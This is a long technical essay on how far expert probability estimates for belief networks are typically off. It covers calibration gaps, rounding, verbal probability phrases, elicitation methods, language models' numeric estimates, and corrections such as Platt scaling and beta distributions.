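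Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal categories each person could use before adding more stopped improving their score by a detectable amount. The average superforecaster could use 11, about as many as steps of 0.1 provide. People who had training, worked in teams or answered more questions could use more categories, while education and numeracy made almost no difference. Some of the advantage of answering more questions may be statistical, because small improvements in score are easier to detect in a larger set of forecasts.

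Fine detail in a probability estimate is worth keeping, although Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubts that it means anything. He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. An estimate that is typically off by 0.15 still contains information, and rounding discards some of it without removing any of the error. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 raises a typical error of 0.15 to 0.153, and rounding to three categories raises it to about 0.18. Someone who thinks an input is off by 0.1 should record that error next to the number and leave the number as it is.

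Rounding extreme answers can crudely correct for overconfidence. When Friedman and colleagues moved everyone's forecasts below 0.14 or above 0.86 to the middle of those ranges, the median score improved by 0.5%, although the mean score got 3.4% worse. A rule fitted to past performance can make the same correction without erasing the difference between 0.88 and 0.98.

### Probability words

The figures above assume that writer and reader agree exactly on the range each phrase covers. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

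Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numbers that people in earlier studies gave for 115 such phrases. In one study, the average for "likely" was 0.72. In another, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. If those answers follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.22, more than twice the variation in the doctors' repeated estimates of heart failure.

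Researchers have also published average probabilities for many phrases, which a builder could use as a conversion table. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reproduces one from a 2022 review by Vogel and others, with a 95% confidence interval around the average for each of 35 phrases. These intervals measure uncertainty about the average, so they can be very narrow even when readers disagree widely. Duan and colleagues' collection typically has 336 ratings per phrase. With that many ratings and a standard deviation of 0.22, the average is known to within about 0.02, but roughly a third of readers would still differ from it by more than 0.22.

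"Possible" is the hardest word to convert to a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies. The average for "possible" was about 37%, but some people put it near zero and others near 50%, so the average describes few of them.

The probabilities people assign to opposite words do not add up to 100% either. In the same compilation, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and those for "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84%. A reader told that the pass is unlikely to close will therefore assume a chance of closure about 15 points lower than one told that it is likely to stay open.

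How people interpret a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common, and also when its consequences are severe, even if the events are equally common. "A small chance of snow" may mean 20% in January and 2% in May, so a table with one number per phrase can't represent both meanings.

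Agreed definitions remove most of this error. For example, the US guidance defines "even chance" as 45–55%. If everyone kept to seven equal ranges, a reader who took the middle of the range would make errors with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Printing the range beside each word would help readers who don't know the definitions. But a builder who takes phrases from existing reports, whose writers followed no such scheme, should allow for an error of around 0.2 from the wording alone.

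### Typing a number, turning a wheel and stretching a bar

The form in which an expert gives a probability also affects the estimate. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, reports that experts prefer marking a scale to writing down numbers, which imply more accuracy than they feel they can provide. Some also believe that each question has a correct answer that someone will check, which makes them less willing to cooperate. She recommends practice on events with known frequencies and sessions of no more than an hour. Decision analysts have more careful procedures for eliciting probabilities, but these take too long for a network that needs hundreds or thousands of them.

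We can't easily tell which method is most accurate, because nobody can observe an expert's belief directly and compare it with the number the expert gives. Quiz questions with known answers don't solve this, because a wrong answer may come from a wrong belief or from a bad translation of a right one. A network built from an expert's estimates may perform well because the expert was excellent, even if the method was poor.

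Wang, Dash and Druzdzel (2001), in *A Method for Evaluating Elicitation Schemes for Probabilities*, got around this by creating experts whose entire experience was on record. They had 28 graduate students play a computer game for 30 minutes, in which a cat moved one cell at a time along a row of twelve to catch a mouse near one end or the other. The mouse was yellow or grey, and the cat's picture showed one of four moods. The player pressed one of two buttons, "move" or "go", and the cat then went left or right with a probability that depended on the situation. A small belief network with randomly assigned probabilities controlled the game. Players earned points for catching mice, and extra course credit for high scores and accurate estimates.

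The program recorded everything each student saw, usually between 400 and 800 moves. The students then stated the probability that the cat would go left or right in each situation. Each of them did this in three ways, in an order that varied from student to student:

- typing the numbers into a table
- adjusting the slices of a pie chart, called a probability wheel
- adjusting the lengths of bars on a marked scale

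The researchers judged each student against the moves that student had seen, so seeing unusual moves did not count against anyone. Suppose a student saw a particular situation 20 times and the cat went left in 15 of them. The observed share is 0.75, but a sensible person who started with no idea would stay a little closer to 0.5. The researchers allowed for this by adding α imaginary moves in each direction. With α = 5, the benchmark is (15 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 0.67. *Building Bayesian Networks*, Wang's doctoral dissertation (2004), reports the results for three values of α because the right one is unknown.

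| Method | Mean squared error, α = 5 | Its square root | Square root, α = 10 | Square root, α = 0.0001 | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed numbers | 0.0850 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 6.9 |
| Wheel | 0.0786 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 6.6 |
| Bar | 0.0758 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 4.9 |

The bar was the fastest method, and it was faster than typing at all three settings (p = 0.03 to 0.05). The wheel's speed was in between, and its differences from the other two could be due to chance. A few students were faster typing because they wanted to enter an exact number such as 0.85 and struggled to drag the bar to it. Wang concludes that a good system should offer more than one method.

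The typical errors of 0.26 to 0.36 include everything the students failed to notice or remember, and the students may have learned very little. Wang says only that the game's probabilities were random. If those probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a student saw each situation about 20 times, then answering 0.5 to every question would have given a typical error of about 0.20 with α = 5, which is smaller than the students' errors. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the errors of a specialist with years of experience.

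The gap between methods is more useful, since each student had the same knowledge all three times. The mean squared error was 0.0092 higher for typing than for the bar. Adding an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.096 (the square root of 0.0092) to the answers given with the bar would cause the same increase. With only 28 students this estimate is rough, but α has little effect on it, since the other two settings give 0.09 and 0.10.

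Later researchers adopted the idea of a learning game. In *Design of the experiments*, a plan for tests with medical, nursing and midwifery students in York, participants treat imaginary patients with one of two pills and then estimate how often the better pill works. Everyone first reads the same results from a trial with six patients, which replaces the guess about α with a known starting point. The plan includes the caveat that real clinicians also learn from publications and colleagues, which the game leaves out.

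### Fewer and simpler questions

Another way to reduce this error is to ask for fewer numbers. Wang describes a network for liver disease that has 72 variables and needs more than 2,000 probabilities. Renooij suggests assuming a simple rule for how causes combine, so that the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of causes instead of doubling with each one.

The usual rule, the noisy-OR, gives each cause its own independent chance of producing the effect. Suppose heavy snow alone closes the pass with probability 0.7, and high wind alone closes it with probability 0.2. The pass stays open only if both fail to close it, so with snow and wind together the chance of closure is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.76, and an expert doesn't have to estimate it. With ten causes, the expert answers ten questions instead of 1,024, plus one more if the pass can close for unlisted reasons.

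Each question is also easier to think about, because the expert imagines only one cause acting. There is some experimental evidence that people give more accurate numbers this way when the causes act independently. When they don't, the rule adds error even if the expert's answers are accurate. If wind blows snow back onto the road behind the ploughs, the true chance with both snow and wind may be 0.95, but the rule will still give 0.76 from careful answers about each separately.

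### Language models that turn phrases into numbers

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a word such as "unlikely" in a report into a number for a network. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving 19 models eleven words or phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", and asking ten times for a number from 0 to 100 for each. The models put the words in the same order as people do, and their numbers agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

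The researchers also tested the models' consistency by giving each one a number, asking for a word to describe it, and asking in a separate conversation what number that word meant. The average error was within 9 points for 12 of the 19 models, and within 4.5 for the best, GPT-5.5. Four smaller models did worse than always answering 50, which would give an average error of 25.

Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its numbers steadier but also introduced new mistakes. When asked for an explanation, GPT-5.4 nano, one of the small models, sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or 90%, although the instructions defined 0 as "will definitely not happen".

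These tests used single words without any context. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and others in which models gave a phrase a higher number when it was attached to a statement they rated as true. People do this too, but much less. This is a problem for a belief network meant to represent an expert's opinion, because the number partly reflects the model's opinion instead. Even a perfectly consistent model cannot recover what a particular writer meant. If one doctor says "likely" for 60% and another for 85%, a model that converts both to 75% is wrong both times.

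Models also use these words, but not always in the way people do. Duan and colleagues converted the hedges in answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to the average probabilities people assign them. The hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, all except GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. Models tended to say "possible" at higher confidence than people do.

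Duan and colleagues propose working out the number for each phrase from the model's own record. Their method collects answers whose correctness is known and gives each phrase the number that best predicts whether the answers containing it were right. Because some phrases are too rare to give a reliable figure, the method also pulls phrases with similar meanings towards similar numbers. A builder with enough of an expert's past statements could do the same for that expert.

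### Language models that estimate probabilities themselves

A builder can also ask a language model for the probability instead of an expert. As with people, the answer depends on the method of asking. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that a language model has no single probability for an answer. One can ask the model to write a number, read its internal probabilities for the next word, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. A review by Steyvers and Peters, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that the confidence models put into words was less reliable and more often too high than the confidence implied by their internal probabilities.

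By 2024 researchers had found that models' probabilities break the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's errors. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured these violations in money. They asked models for the probabilities of related stock price events and calculated the largest sure profit a bettor could make from a Dutch book against those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 0.25 chance that a share will rise by more than 3% and a 0.30 chance that it will rise by more than 5%. A bettor who buys a bet that pays $1 on the first event for 25 cents, and sells one on the second for 30 cents, will make at least 5 cents whatever the share does.

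This test doesn't require known outcomes, so it works even for events that nobody can check yet. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, which was greater when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the incoherence about tenfold, so a network builder who adds background text to help the model may make its estimates less coherent.

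The newest models do well on a more controlled test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models sets of records from which the exact probabilities can be calculated, then checked whether each model's direct estimate for an event agreed with the one implied by its other estimates. In the mountain-pass network, the inputs imply a 0.28 chance of closure, so a model that gave those inputs but directly estimated 0.30 would have a discrepancy of 0.10 in log-odds. The average discrepancy was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, which is 2 to 3 percentage points for a probability near 0.5 and less for one near 0 or 1.

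Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The most coherent ones used 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. But the questions in this test came with all the relevant data. When a builder asks how often a rare tumour spreads, the model has no such data, and its answers could be perfectly coherent and all wrong.

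A model's incoherence is hard to see inside a belief network. Any table entries between 0 and 1, with each row adding up to 1, define a consistent set of probabilities, so the program will report no contradiction. The builder can detect the incoherence only by asking the model for more numbers than the network needs. For example, the builder could ask the model directly for the chance of closure and compare the answer with the 0.28 that the network calculates. A model can answer such extra questions almost immediately, unlike a busy expert.

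## The argument for an error of 0.1 to 0.2

Someone building a belief network may have hundreds of probabilities from an expert and no records to check them against. The rule of thumb is that such estimates are usually off by 0.1 to 0.2. No published guide or system appears to give this range as a measurement, so the case for it depends on separate measurements of overconfidence, random variation and rounding.

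### Similar figures in print

The closest published figures come from intelligence work. In 1951, US analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their odds ran from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. He and a colleague then drew up a chart:

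| Phrase | Probability (%) | Give or take (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 | 6 |
| Probable | 75 | 12 |
| Chances about even | 50 | 10 |
| Probably not | 30 | 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7 | 5 |

Kent did not measure these widths, though they resemble the low end of the rule of thumb. He picked five points on the scale and attached a phrase to each, so a width shows the range of probabilities a writer may use the phrase for, not how accurate the analysts were. The figures are loose even as definitions. Kent lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% on the chart, but in a note to readers he puts it at about 25%.

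Another possible source is *How Humans Process Uncertain Knowledge*, a 1987 guide by Hink and Woods for engineers who build programs from experts' knowledge. Hink and Woods warn that an expert will use only about seven levels of confidence, however fine the scale. They base this on experiments in which people sorted stimuli by a single property, such as loudness, and could use only five to nine ranks efficiently. Dividing a scale from 0 to 1 into five to nine equal steps makes each step 0.20 to 0.11 wide, which is almost exactly the rule-of-thumb band. This may be a coincidence, and the width of a step is not the size of an error, because someone who rounds to the nearest step of 0.2 is off by at most 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

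MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised doctors on infections, also used the number 0.2. Its rules used "certainty factors" to express how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, and the program ignored support of 0.2 or less. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the program's development, explains that the team wanted to stop it from following weak leads and asking doctors needless questions. The cut-off was not based on errors in the experts' numbers. Some experts could have said how much they doubted a number, but MYCIN had no way to record this.

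In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) tested belief networks by adding random errors to the probabilities, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 in base-10 log-odds. Even at the lowest setting, an error of one standard deviation moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.91. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) thought that 3 was unrealistic and stopped at 2. They based this on plots of the altered probabilities, not on studies of the errors people make. Their main experiment went up in steps of 0.5, and an error of one standard deviation at the 0.5 setting moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.76. An error of 0.1 to 0.2 at the middle of the probability scale corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.37, which falls between their first two settings,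 0 and 0.5.

### Five premises and a sum

The argument for the band has five premises:

1. A stated probability can be wrong by some standard.
2. Its systematic error, the part that goes the same way on average, is often around 0.1.
3. Its random error is of similar size.
4. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.
5. The probabilities that experts give to a system resemble the judgments that psychologists have studied.

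Take a systematic error of 0.08, a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a rounding error with a standard deviation of 0.03. These values are illustrative. The total is

√(0.08² + 0.10² + 0.03²) = √0.0173 ≈ 0.13.

Squaring the parts of the error gives the largest ones the most weight. Without any rounding the total would still be 0.13, while halving the random error would reduce it to 0.10. Asking a second expert therefore helps much more than asking the first for a second decimal place, which makes little difference.

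The 0.13 is a typical error, not a maximum. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, slightly more than half of the answers are off by less than 0.1, about a third are off by 0.1 to 0.2, and about one in eight is off by more than 0.2. In a network with a thousand probabilities, more than a hundred would be off by more than 0.2.

The formula assumes that the three parts are unrelated, so that they cancel about as often as they reinforce each other. Some correlation is plausible, because an overconfident person moves answers away from 0.5, and may move an answer that noise has already raised to 0.8 further than one at 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 between the systematic and random parts would give a total of 0.16. In the worst case, where all three parts always push the same way, these inputs would add up to 0.21, just above the band.

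The table repeats the sum with values from the earlier sections. The random error of 0.09 is the scatter in the answers of doctors who judged the same case twice. The 0.13 also includes the differences between people, and it applies when a builder picks one expert out of several. The 0.06 applies to an average of four people's answers. The last part of the sum is the error from rounding or from using a word instead of a number.

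| Judgment | Systematic | Random | Rounding or wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four people, with the gap of tournament forecasters | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| One person, with the gap of laboratory quizzes | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| The same, allowing for the choice of person | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| One person, with the gap of medical residents | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
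| One person, laboratory gap, answer given as a word | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| One person, with the gap of the officials' "10%" answers | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| One person, with the gap of the officials' "90%" answers | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Each row mixes results from studies of different people and tasks, so the second decimal place means little. The totals run from 0.07 to 0.34, and most of that spread comes from systematic error. Random error varied less between studies, although the weather estimates that Costello and Watts collected suggest a scatter of 0.14 for students, 1.5 times the doctors'.

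### Events that happen only once

Some events seem to have no right probability to measure an error against. Kent gives the example of an airfield in a reconnaissance photograph. The airfield either is or isn't military, even if the analyst has only indirect evidence. But perhaps nobody knows whether its owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided. If an analyst gives a 0.6 probability that they will, it is not clear what would make that estimate off by 0.1.

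Defining the right value for a probability is less of a problem for belief networks than for intelligence reports, because most of the numbers in a network's tables are frequencies among cases of one kind. Random error can be detected without a right value, by comparing two answers from the same person to the same question.

A strict subjectivist would count the random error but not the systematic error. Renooij advises builders to tell experts that there are no right or wrong answers and that their numbers need only represent their own knowledge and judgment. By that standard, the total error is √(0.10² + 0.03²), or about 0.10, which is at the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range.

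That advice may help relax a nervous expert, but it is a poor standard for the system. A program that recommends a treatment uses the doctor's number as a description of patients. If the doctor believes that 80% of such patients have pneumonia when about a third do, the program will give bad advice even if it records the belief accurately.

Even when an event happens only once, we can call an estimate wrong if the same information supports a better one. Someone who knew only that one of Friedman's security officials had said 90% should have used 57%, the share of such statements that were true. Friedman similarly advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60% than to 90%, and to adjust other people's advice in the same way. This error is measured over a class of answers, so it depends on which class we choose. A weather forecaster's 90% would need almost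 no correction.

### What a calibration gap leaves out

The systematic errors in the table are calibration gaps, which are averages over many answers. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as they did for the road manager whose estimates of 0.7 looked perfectly calibrated although each was off by 0.2.

We can write down how the gap relates to the error of single answers. Take all the answers with the same stated probability p, and suppose that the right values for those questions have an average of m and a standard deviation of s. Then

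mean squared error = (p − m)² + s².

The first part is the squared calibration gap, so the typical error is never smaller than the gap. For the road manager, p and m are both 0.7 and s is 0.2, so the gap is zero and the typical error is 0.2. For a laboratory gap of 0.09 and right values that vary by 0.15, the typical error is 0.17. Estimating s requires questions with known frequencies, because a single outcome shows only whether the event happened.

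Averaging over people also hides individual errors. If a builder knows only that her expert resembles the untrained Good Judgment forecasters who worked alone, she has their average gap of 4.3 points and a spread of about 7 points between forecasters. Her expert's gap is then typically √(0.043² + 0.07²), or about 0.08. A small average gap is therefore compatible with the 0.08 in the illustrative sum.

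Some systematic errors depend on the question rather than the person. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, the clinicians' average error ranged from 8 points on one question to 62 on another, so no single calibration gap would describe them.

### Counting noise twice

Adding overconfidence to random error may count the same error twice, because noise alone can make an unbiased person look overconfident. In the earlier example, the judge is unbiased, and her noise and the true log-odds both have a standard deviation of 1. When she says 0.9, the events happen about 73% of the time, so her calibration gap is about 0.17. The same noise makes her repeated answers to a question vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 on average.

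A builder who treats the 0.17 as systematic error and the 0.19 as random error gets a total of about 0.25. The right values behind her 0.9s have an average of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the formula for single answers gives a typical error of √(0.17² + 0.13²), or about 0.21. The builder's total is about a fifth too large because it counts some of the error twice.

This objection weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it. Even on the extreme assumption that noise caused all the overconfidence in the illustrative sum, removing the systematic part leaves 0.10, the figure the strict subjectivist reaches. The objection makes little difference to the officials' 90% answers, because noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points, and a gap that large exceeds the 0.1 to 0.2 band even with nothing added to it.

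A builder can avoid the problem by measuring the expert's total error without splitting it. She can ask the expert 30 questions from the expert's own field whose frequencies are on record, then calculate the root-mean-square difference between the answers and those frequencies. If the errors are roughly normal, the result will usually be within about 13% of the true figure, so a measured error of 0.15 would mean a true error of roughly 0.13 to 0.17. Renooij recommends practice on events with known frequencies as part of an expert's training, so collecting the answers would take little extra work. The result will apply to the rest of the network only if the remaining questions are no harder. They may well be harder, since the builder is asking an expert about them because there are no records.

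### Quick answers and careful ones

Most of the measured errors come from people who spent a few seconds on each survey or quiz question. The psychologist Ward Edwards argued that these results may not apply to experts who supply numbers for a belief network, and Renooij summarises his reasons. The experts know the subject, whereas typical overconfidence studies gave students general-knowledge questions. Experts can also learn the skill of stating probabilities, and the network's builder can check their numbers during the session and let them revise.

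Edwards used one such check when he built a network. The expert compared the probabilities of the same variable under different conditions and considered whether the differences made sense, for example whether a closed pass was really seven times as likely with heavy snow as without it. With these comparisons in mind, the expert gave nearly the same numbers when Edwards asked again. This is evidence that careful work can reduce the random part of the error, but two answers can agree and both be too high.

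Later studies suggest that knowing the subject is not enough to make probability estimates accurate. The clinicians who overestimated the chance of disease were judging kinds of patients they see at work, and the leaders of clinical trials were 16 points too optimistic about the main result of their own trials. Friedman's officials had the same calibration as members of the public on questions about international affairs.

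The experts with the best records, such as weather forecasters, soon learn what happened. Experts who supply probabilities for a network often can't, because many of its events are unobservable, as Renooij points out. For example, a doctor may never find out how far a tumour had grown in a patient who did not have an operation. In this respect, the doctor is more like the clinicians in the survey than a weather forecaster.

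It is also unclear how carefully experts estimate the probabilities in a large network. The slow methods of decision analysts are impractical there, and the faster ones are more prone to bias, although Renooij cites researchers who doubt that the slow methods are any better. In 2001 she knew of no systematic study that compared the methods for use with belief networks. A study by Wang, Dash and Druzdzel, published the same year, used a cat-and-mouse game to test students, not specialists. Renooij also mentions that experts may state too much confidence because they feel that an expert ought not to be uncertain.

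Discussion among experts doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Friedman notes that groups with varied views sometimes reduce their members' biases, while groups of like-minded people can become more extreme. For example, two specialists from the same hospital may agree on 0.9 because they persuaded each other.

The claim that network inputs resemble the judgments in these studies has the least direct evidence of the five premises. A careful session with a specialist probably reduces the random error, which brings the total error towards 0.1. It helps much less when the specialist doesn't know the question's base rate, and the error can then stay far above 0.2.

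### Fixed widths near 0 and 1

An error of plus or minus 0.1 is useless for very rare events and already a problem for a stated probability of 0.1. Henrion and colleagues point out that the range then runs from 0, which means impossible, to 0.2, twice the stated value. Larger errors can also push a probability below 0 or above 1, so a program that adds them has to limit the result to between 0 and 1.

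The effect appears in the mountain-pass network, where the pass closes with probability 0.7 in heavy snow and 0.1 without it. If the pass has closed, the program multiplies the odds of heavy snow by 0.7/0.1, or 7, which raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.75. Changing the 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.8 moves this result only to 0.72 or 0.77. Changing the 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the result to 0.60, and changing the 0.1 to 0 raises the result to 1.

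Errors near 0 and 1 are also lopsided. Henrion and colleagues describe an expert whose best estimate of how often a disease causes a certain finding is 0.9. She is sure the true figure is below 1 but would not be surprised by 0.7. A symmetric width of 0.1 would be too large above 0.9 and too small below it.

Kent narrowed his margins to 6 points at 93% and 5 points at 7%, which keeps the ranges between 0% and 100%. But narrower margins do not suit every question. When Friedman's officials said 90%, their error was far more than 6 points and larger than at most other points on the scale. The usual way to keep ranges between 0% and 100% is to express the error in log-odds, where a fixed margin covers a smaller range of probabilities towards either end.

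A fixed error width causes problems even for probabilities well away from 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 0.13 and normal errors, 95% of the right values lie within about 0.25 of the stated one. That range stays between 0 and 1 only for stated probabilities from about 0.25 to 0.75. Even within those limits the range is wide. For a stated probability of 0.7, it runs from 0.45 to 0.95, so the right value could be below 0.5.

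### Where the band applies

An error of 0.1 to 0.2 is a reasonable starting point for one expert's single estimate of a probability, if the estimate is between about 0.25 and 0.75 and nobody has checked the expert's earlier answers. The expert should also have seen many similar cases, because the gaps measured in the laboratory do not cover people who are guessing a base rate. Under these conditions the sums give an error of about 0.13 to 0.16, and the objections about double counting and subjective belief lower it no further than about 0.10.

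The average of several well-calibrated people's estimates has an error of about 0.07, which is below the 0.1 to 0.2 band. Forecasters who get regular feedback, such as those at the US weather service and on the trained tournament teams, also fall below the band, at least judging by their calibration gaps. Assuming an error of 0.15 for either group would discard information in their estimates.

An error of 0.1 to 0.2 is too small for quick answers to hard factual questions, for probabilities a builder took from words in a report, and for estimates of a disease after a test result. The clinicians' median estimate for pneumonia before an X-ray was 80%, but the highest figure the research supports is 42%. With a standard deviation of 0.15, those figures are 2.5 standard deviations apart.

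## Ways to represent the error in a system's inputs

A builder should correct for bias in an input by changing the number, and account for noise by widening the range around it. For the road manager's 0.7, that means correcting the bias first and then choosing how to represent the remaining error.

### Correcting the number

The usual correction works in log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b.

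A slope a below 1 pulls answers towards 0.5, and a slope above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The intercept b moves all answers up or down. Statisticians call this adjustment Platt scaling. The factor of 2.2 that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian analysts' forecasts is a slope with an intercept of zero.

Correcting the estimates of Friedman's security officials takes both a slope and an intercept. Statements they rated 90% and 10% likely were true 57% and 32% of the time. In log-odds, the ratings are 2.20 and −2.20, and the observed shares are 0.28 and −0.75. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.24, which corrects the overconfidence, and an intercept of −0.24, which corrects the lean towards "true". The line predicts that statements rated 80% and 95% likely would be true 52% and 61% of the time, and the actual figures were 55% and 62%. It changes an official's 0.7 to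 0.49.

A builder usually knows only whether each event happened, not the percentage of similar events that did. The standard method chooses the a and b that minimise the log loss, which penalises each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits language-model forecasts this way. It uses one slope and one intercept for questions from all nine of its sources, plus a small offset for each source.

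The fit needs past answers from the same person, on the same kind of question, with known outcomes. Suppose the right slope for an expert is 0.5, half of her answers are 0.1 or 0.9, and half are 0.3 or 0.7. After 50 answers, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 0.19. Her 0.9 should become 0.75, but it could easily come out from 0.66 to 0.82. After 200 answers, that range narrows to 0.71 to 0.79.

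When a person has given fewer answers, a builder can also use other people's records. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits one correction to all its data and another to each group of questions, then gives the group's correction a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of outcomes in the group. Applied to experts, this rule would give a person's own record a weight of one sixth after 10 answers and one half after 50.

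A correction can make forecasts worse on new kinds of questions. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, fitted a version of Platt scaling to language models' forecasts on two prediction platforms. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the scaling improved the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.142 on later questions from the same platforms, but worsened it from 0.238 to 0.251 on a third platform.

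Taking a slope from earlier work without fitting it is riskier still. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that Platt scaling, which pushed its language-model forecasts towards 0 and 1, was the best of several statistical corrections. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.7), which earlier work had used because language models tend to stay too close to 0.5. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The models that Dai and colleagues tested were overconfident, so their forecasts needed to move towards 0.5 instead.

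Averages of several forecasts need a slope of their own, often above 1, because a plain average is too cautious when the forecasters know different things. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one toss land heads and give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The average is right if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses, the right answer is 3/4, which requires a slope of about 1.6. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone which case applies. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises such adjustments as ad hoc repairs to averages that rest on an unrealistic model of how people forecast. A builder who uses these adjustments should fit the slope to averages formed in the same way as those the system will receive.

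### Intervals and beta distributions

Suppose the corrected value is 0.7 and the remaining error is typically 0.1, or 0.2 for a less reliable expert.

The simplest way to represent the error in a probability estimate is an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8. Experts find intervals easy to give. An interval with hard limits rules out every value outside it and gives no value inside it more weight than another. Few experts believe either, and 0.81 is hardly impossible if 0.79 is plausible.

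A beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows which values are more plausible. It has two settings, α and β, and its height at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1). Its mean m is α/(α + β), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). For a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1,

α + β = (0.7 × 0.3)/0.1² − 1 = 20,

so α is 14 and β is 6. Beta(14, 6) puts 95% of its weight between 0.49 and 0.87. For a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum is 4.25 and the distribution is about Beta(3, 1.3), with 95% of its weight between 0.25 and 0.98.

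The sum α + β works like a number of remembered cases. An expert whose 0.7 is off by about 0.1 contributes as much information as a record of 20 snowy nights with 14 closures, and one who is off by about 0.2 contributes as much as four nights. A builder can use this to decide whether to consult an expert or look for records. A log of only 40 comparable nights would be more informative than either expert.

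The builder also needs to know whether the expert's single number is a mean or a most likely value. Beta(3, 1.3) has a mean of 0.7 but peaks at 0.88. If an expert gives 0.7 as the most likely value, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the beta distribution that peaks at 0.7 has a mean of only 0.62. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites research showing that experts tend to report the most likely value instead of the mean, and it fits its distributions accordingly.

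### Odds and errors near 0 and 1

Converting a fixed margin to odds keeps it usable for probabilities near 0 and 1. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, so a margin of 0.1 becomes a factor of 1.5 in the odds. A margin of 0.2 becomes a factor of 2.33.

| Stated probability | Plus or minus 0.1 | Odds off by a factor of 1.5 | Odds off by a factor of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
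| 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.007 to 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 to 1.09 | 0.985 to 0.993 | 0.977 to 0.996 |

A builder can turn these factors into a normal distribution on the log-odds. For an input of 0.7, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.41 (the logarithm of 1.5) or 0.85 (the logarithm of 2.33). Two thirds of the weight then lies in the ranges that the table gives for 0.7. Henrion and colleagues used this form in their noise experiments, partly because evidence adds in log-odds. When a program combines many independent findings with uncertain weights, the error in the total tends towards a normal distribution.

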